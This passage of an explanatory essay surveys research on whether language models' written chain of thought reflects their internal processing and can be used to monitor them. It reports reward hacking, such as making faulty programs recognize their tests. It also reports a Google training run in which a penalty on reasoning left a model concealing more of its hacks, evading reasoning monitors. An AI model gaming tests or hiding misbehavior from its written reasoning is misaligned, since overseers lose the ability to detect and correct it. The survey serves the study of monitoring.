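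*Reasoning Theater* takes its title from reasoning text that continues as if the answer were still open when the model has already settled on one. To find such cases, Boppana and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and stopped the chain of thought at many points. At each point they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small program trained to pick out information from a model's internal states, predicted the answer from those states.
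- The researchers made the model answer immediately, without finishing its reasoning.
- A second model read the text so far and named the answer if the text had indicated one.

They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two models whose internal states anyone can examine, on an easier set of questions that mostly require recall and a harder set of graduate-level science questions. On the easier set, the first two methods were accurate almost from the beginning, while the reader of the text reached similar accuracy only later. The table shows the difference in how quickly the methods' accuracy rose over the course of the text. A figure near zero means that the internal answer and the text developed at about the same pace.

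| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Immediate answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. On hard questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became readable inside the model only as the written reasoning progressed, which suggests it needed the steps. For GPT-OSS, about half of the gap remained on the hard questions.

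Some of the gap may come from the second model's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it not to name an answer if the text didn't yet support one, and many good solutions don't state their conclusion until the end. A person can also be fairly sure of an answer and still have good reason to check it. But the checking here rarely changed the answer. When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe predicted an answer confidently, they removed up to 80% of the text on the easier questions with similar accuracy, compared with 30% on the harder ones.

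The largest version of DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer much earlier than the smallest one did, which suggests that more capable models will need written reasoning for fewer questions. OpenAI's later findings are consistent with this.

Some of the written reasoning did reflect the model's internal processing. Models sometimes write that they have made a mistake and should go back. Boppana and colleagues found such passages almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. Their results were mixed on whether the passages and the shifts happened at the same moment. Such a passage is therefore a sign that the model's answer was unsettled, but not a reliable sign of when it changed.

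### Following the text and the internal states together

Researchers can also change the written reasoning and measure how the model's internal states change. Li and colleagues had Qwen 3-4B judge requests for music playlists, some of which were hateful or harmful. They inserted a flawed step halfway through the model's reasoning, then measured how closely its internal states matched the pattern that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones.

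In cases the researchers called easy, the flawed step had only a small, brief effect on the model's internal states. In hard cases, those states shifted and stayed different for several steps. This suggests that the model was using the text in the hard cases and mostly ignoring it in the easy ones. However, the researchers had defined hard cases as those in which inserted errors made the model perform worse, so we should expect its internal states to change more in those cases too. The new finding is that the change lasted. The experiment tested only one small model, on requests that another model had made up.

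Models sometimes write a mistake in their reasoning but don't use it in later steps. Barez and colleagues describe a case where a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then later adds 13, the correct length, without noting the correction. Like the woman who says "351" but still gets the right product, the model can't have been relying on the number it wrote.

The most detailed comparison so far is in Wang, He and colleagues' *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026). They translated a model's internal states into the words those states tend to make the model write, then plotted the internal states and the written reasoning on the same scale from the beginning of a chain of thought to the end. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the two followed more similar paths when the reasoning was faithful, especially toward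 the end of the chain.

The researchers then trained a detector on these internal patterns. They averaged its accuracy on faithful examples with its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector averaged 0.75 with one model and 0.74 with another, about nine points better than the best alternative for each. On some hard biology questions, one version scored only 0.60.

A score of 0.75 is too low to rely on in any single case, and the detector can be only as good as the labels it learned from. A simpler method scored lower, which may matter more in practice. When Wang and colleagues had a language model judge faithfulness by reading the first model's reasoning, it averaged less than 0.58 across the five sets of questions, so reading a chain of thought carefully is apparently not a good way to find out whether it is faithful.

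### A penalty that taught a model to leave things out

In a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's chain of thought as well. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as making a faulty program pass its tests by having it recognize them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result of this run to explain why the company doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

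Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose, as a rough assumption, that the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model would have mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it would mention 80 and leave out 46. Someone who counted only the hacks mentioned in the written reasoning would conclude that the problem had eased slightly, when the number left out had roughly quadrupled.

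Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, presumably to whatever assigned the rewards. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence, rather than training in general. This was one small run that was not part of any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

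We know only that Google's model kept taking the shortcuts. Watson thought that a hushed child goes on talking to itself, but we don't know whether anything like the missing sentences continued inside the model.

### What readers can learn from incomplete reasoning

A chain of thought can be incomplete without being false. If a model adds 36 and 59 by two internal routes and writes down only one, the written route may still have contributed to the answer. Barez and colleagues describe such text as "lossy, not false" and think it can be useful once someone has checked it. They are most critical of text that gives the wrong reason for an answer, as in the hint experiments.

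Written reasoning can be incomplete and still be especially useful for finding misbehavior, as long as it reveals the misbehavior often enough. If a model writes that it will make the program recognize the tests, and then does so, its reasoning is strong evidence of what went wrong. Even after Google's accidental penalty, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for reading models' reasoning on these grounds. They accept that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and recommend using the method alongside others. Barez and colleagues agree that people should keep using chain of thought for monitoring, but they object to treating the text as an explanation without testing it. They estimate that 21.7% of a sample of 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought did this, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical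 AI. These figures are rough because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different inferences. A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of cheating, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model did nothing wrong, and training like Google's weakens that evidence further. A hospital checking whether a model based a diagnosis on the patient's symptoms needs the written reasoning to be complete, while someone looking for cheating does not.

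Developers may be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about what it writes next. Nobody has to label reasoning as good or bad, so the model is not simply learning to please a particular reader. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it made some ordinary models' unsafe responses easier to predict. But reasoning can help a reader predict an answer without describing how the model reached it. For example, the numbers 5 and 9 would help a reader predict 17 even if the model had used the shortcut.

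OpenAI, by contrast, expects that overall, more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Its researchers found that better models can do more without writing, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. They say that how much a model can do without writing and how well it controls its written reasoning are both imperfect measures of how easy it is to monitor.

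None of these findings depends on whether children speak silently before they speak aloud. Whether McGinn or Vygotsky is right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out most of the hints, and DeepSeek-R1 had its answers to easy questions ready early. The results also differ between models, tasks and training methods, so a developer has to test each new model on the kind of work it will do, but sometimes the test doesn't exist yet. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any model available in October 2026, but nobody knew this when it came out because researchers had not yet built a benchmark to measure it.
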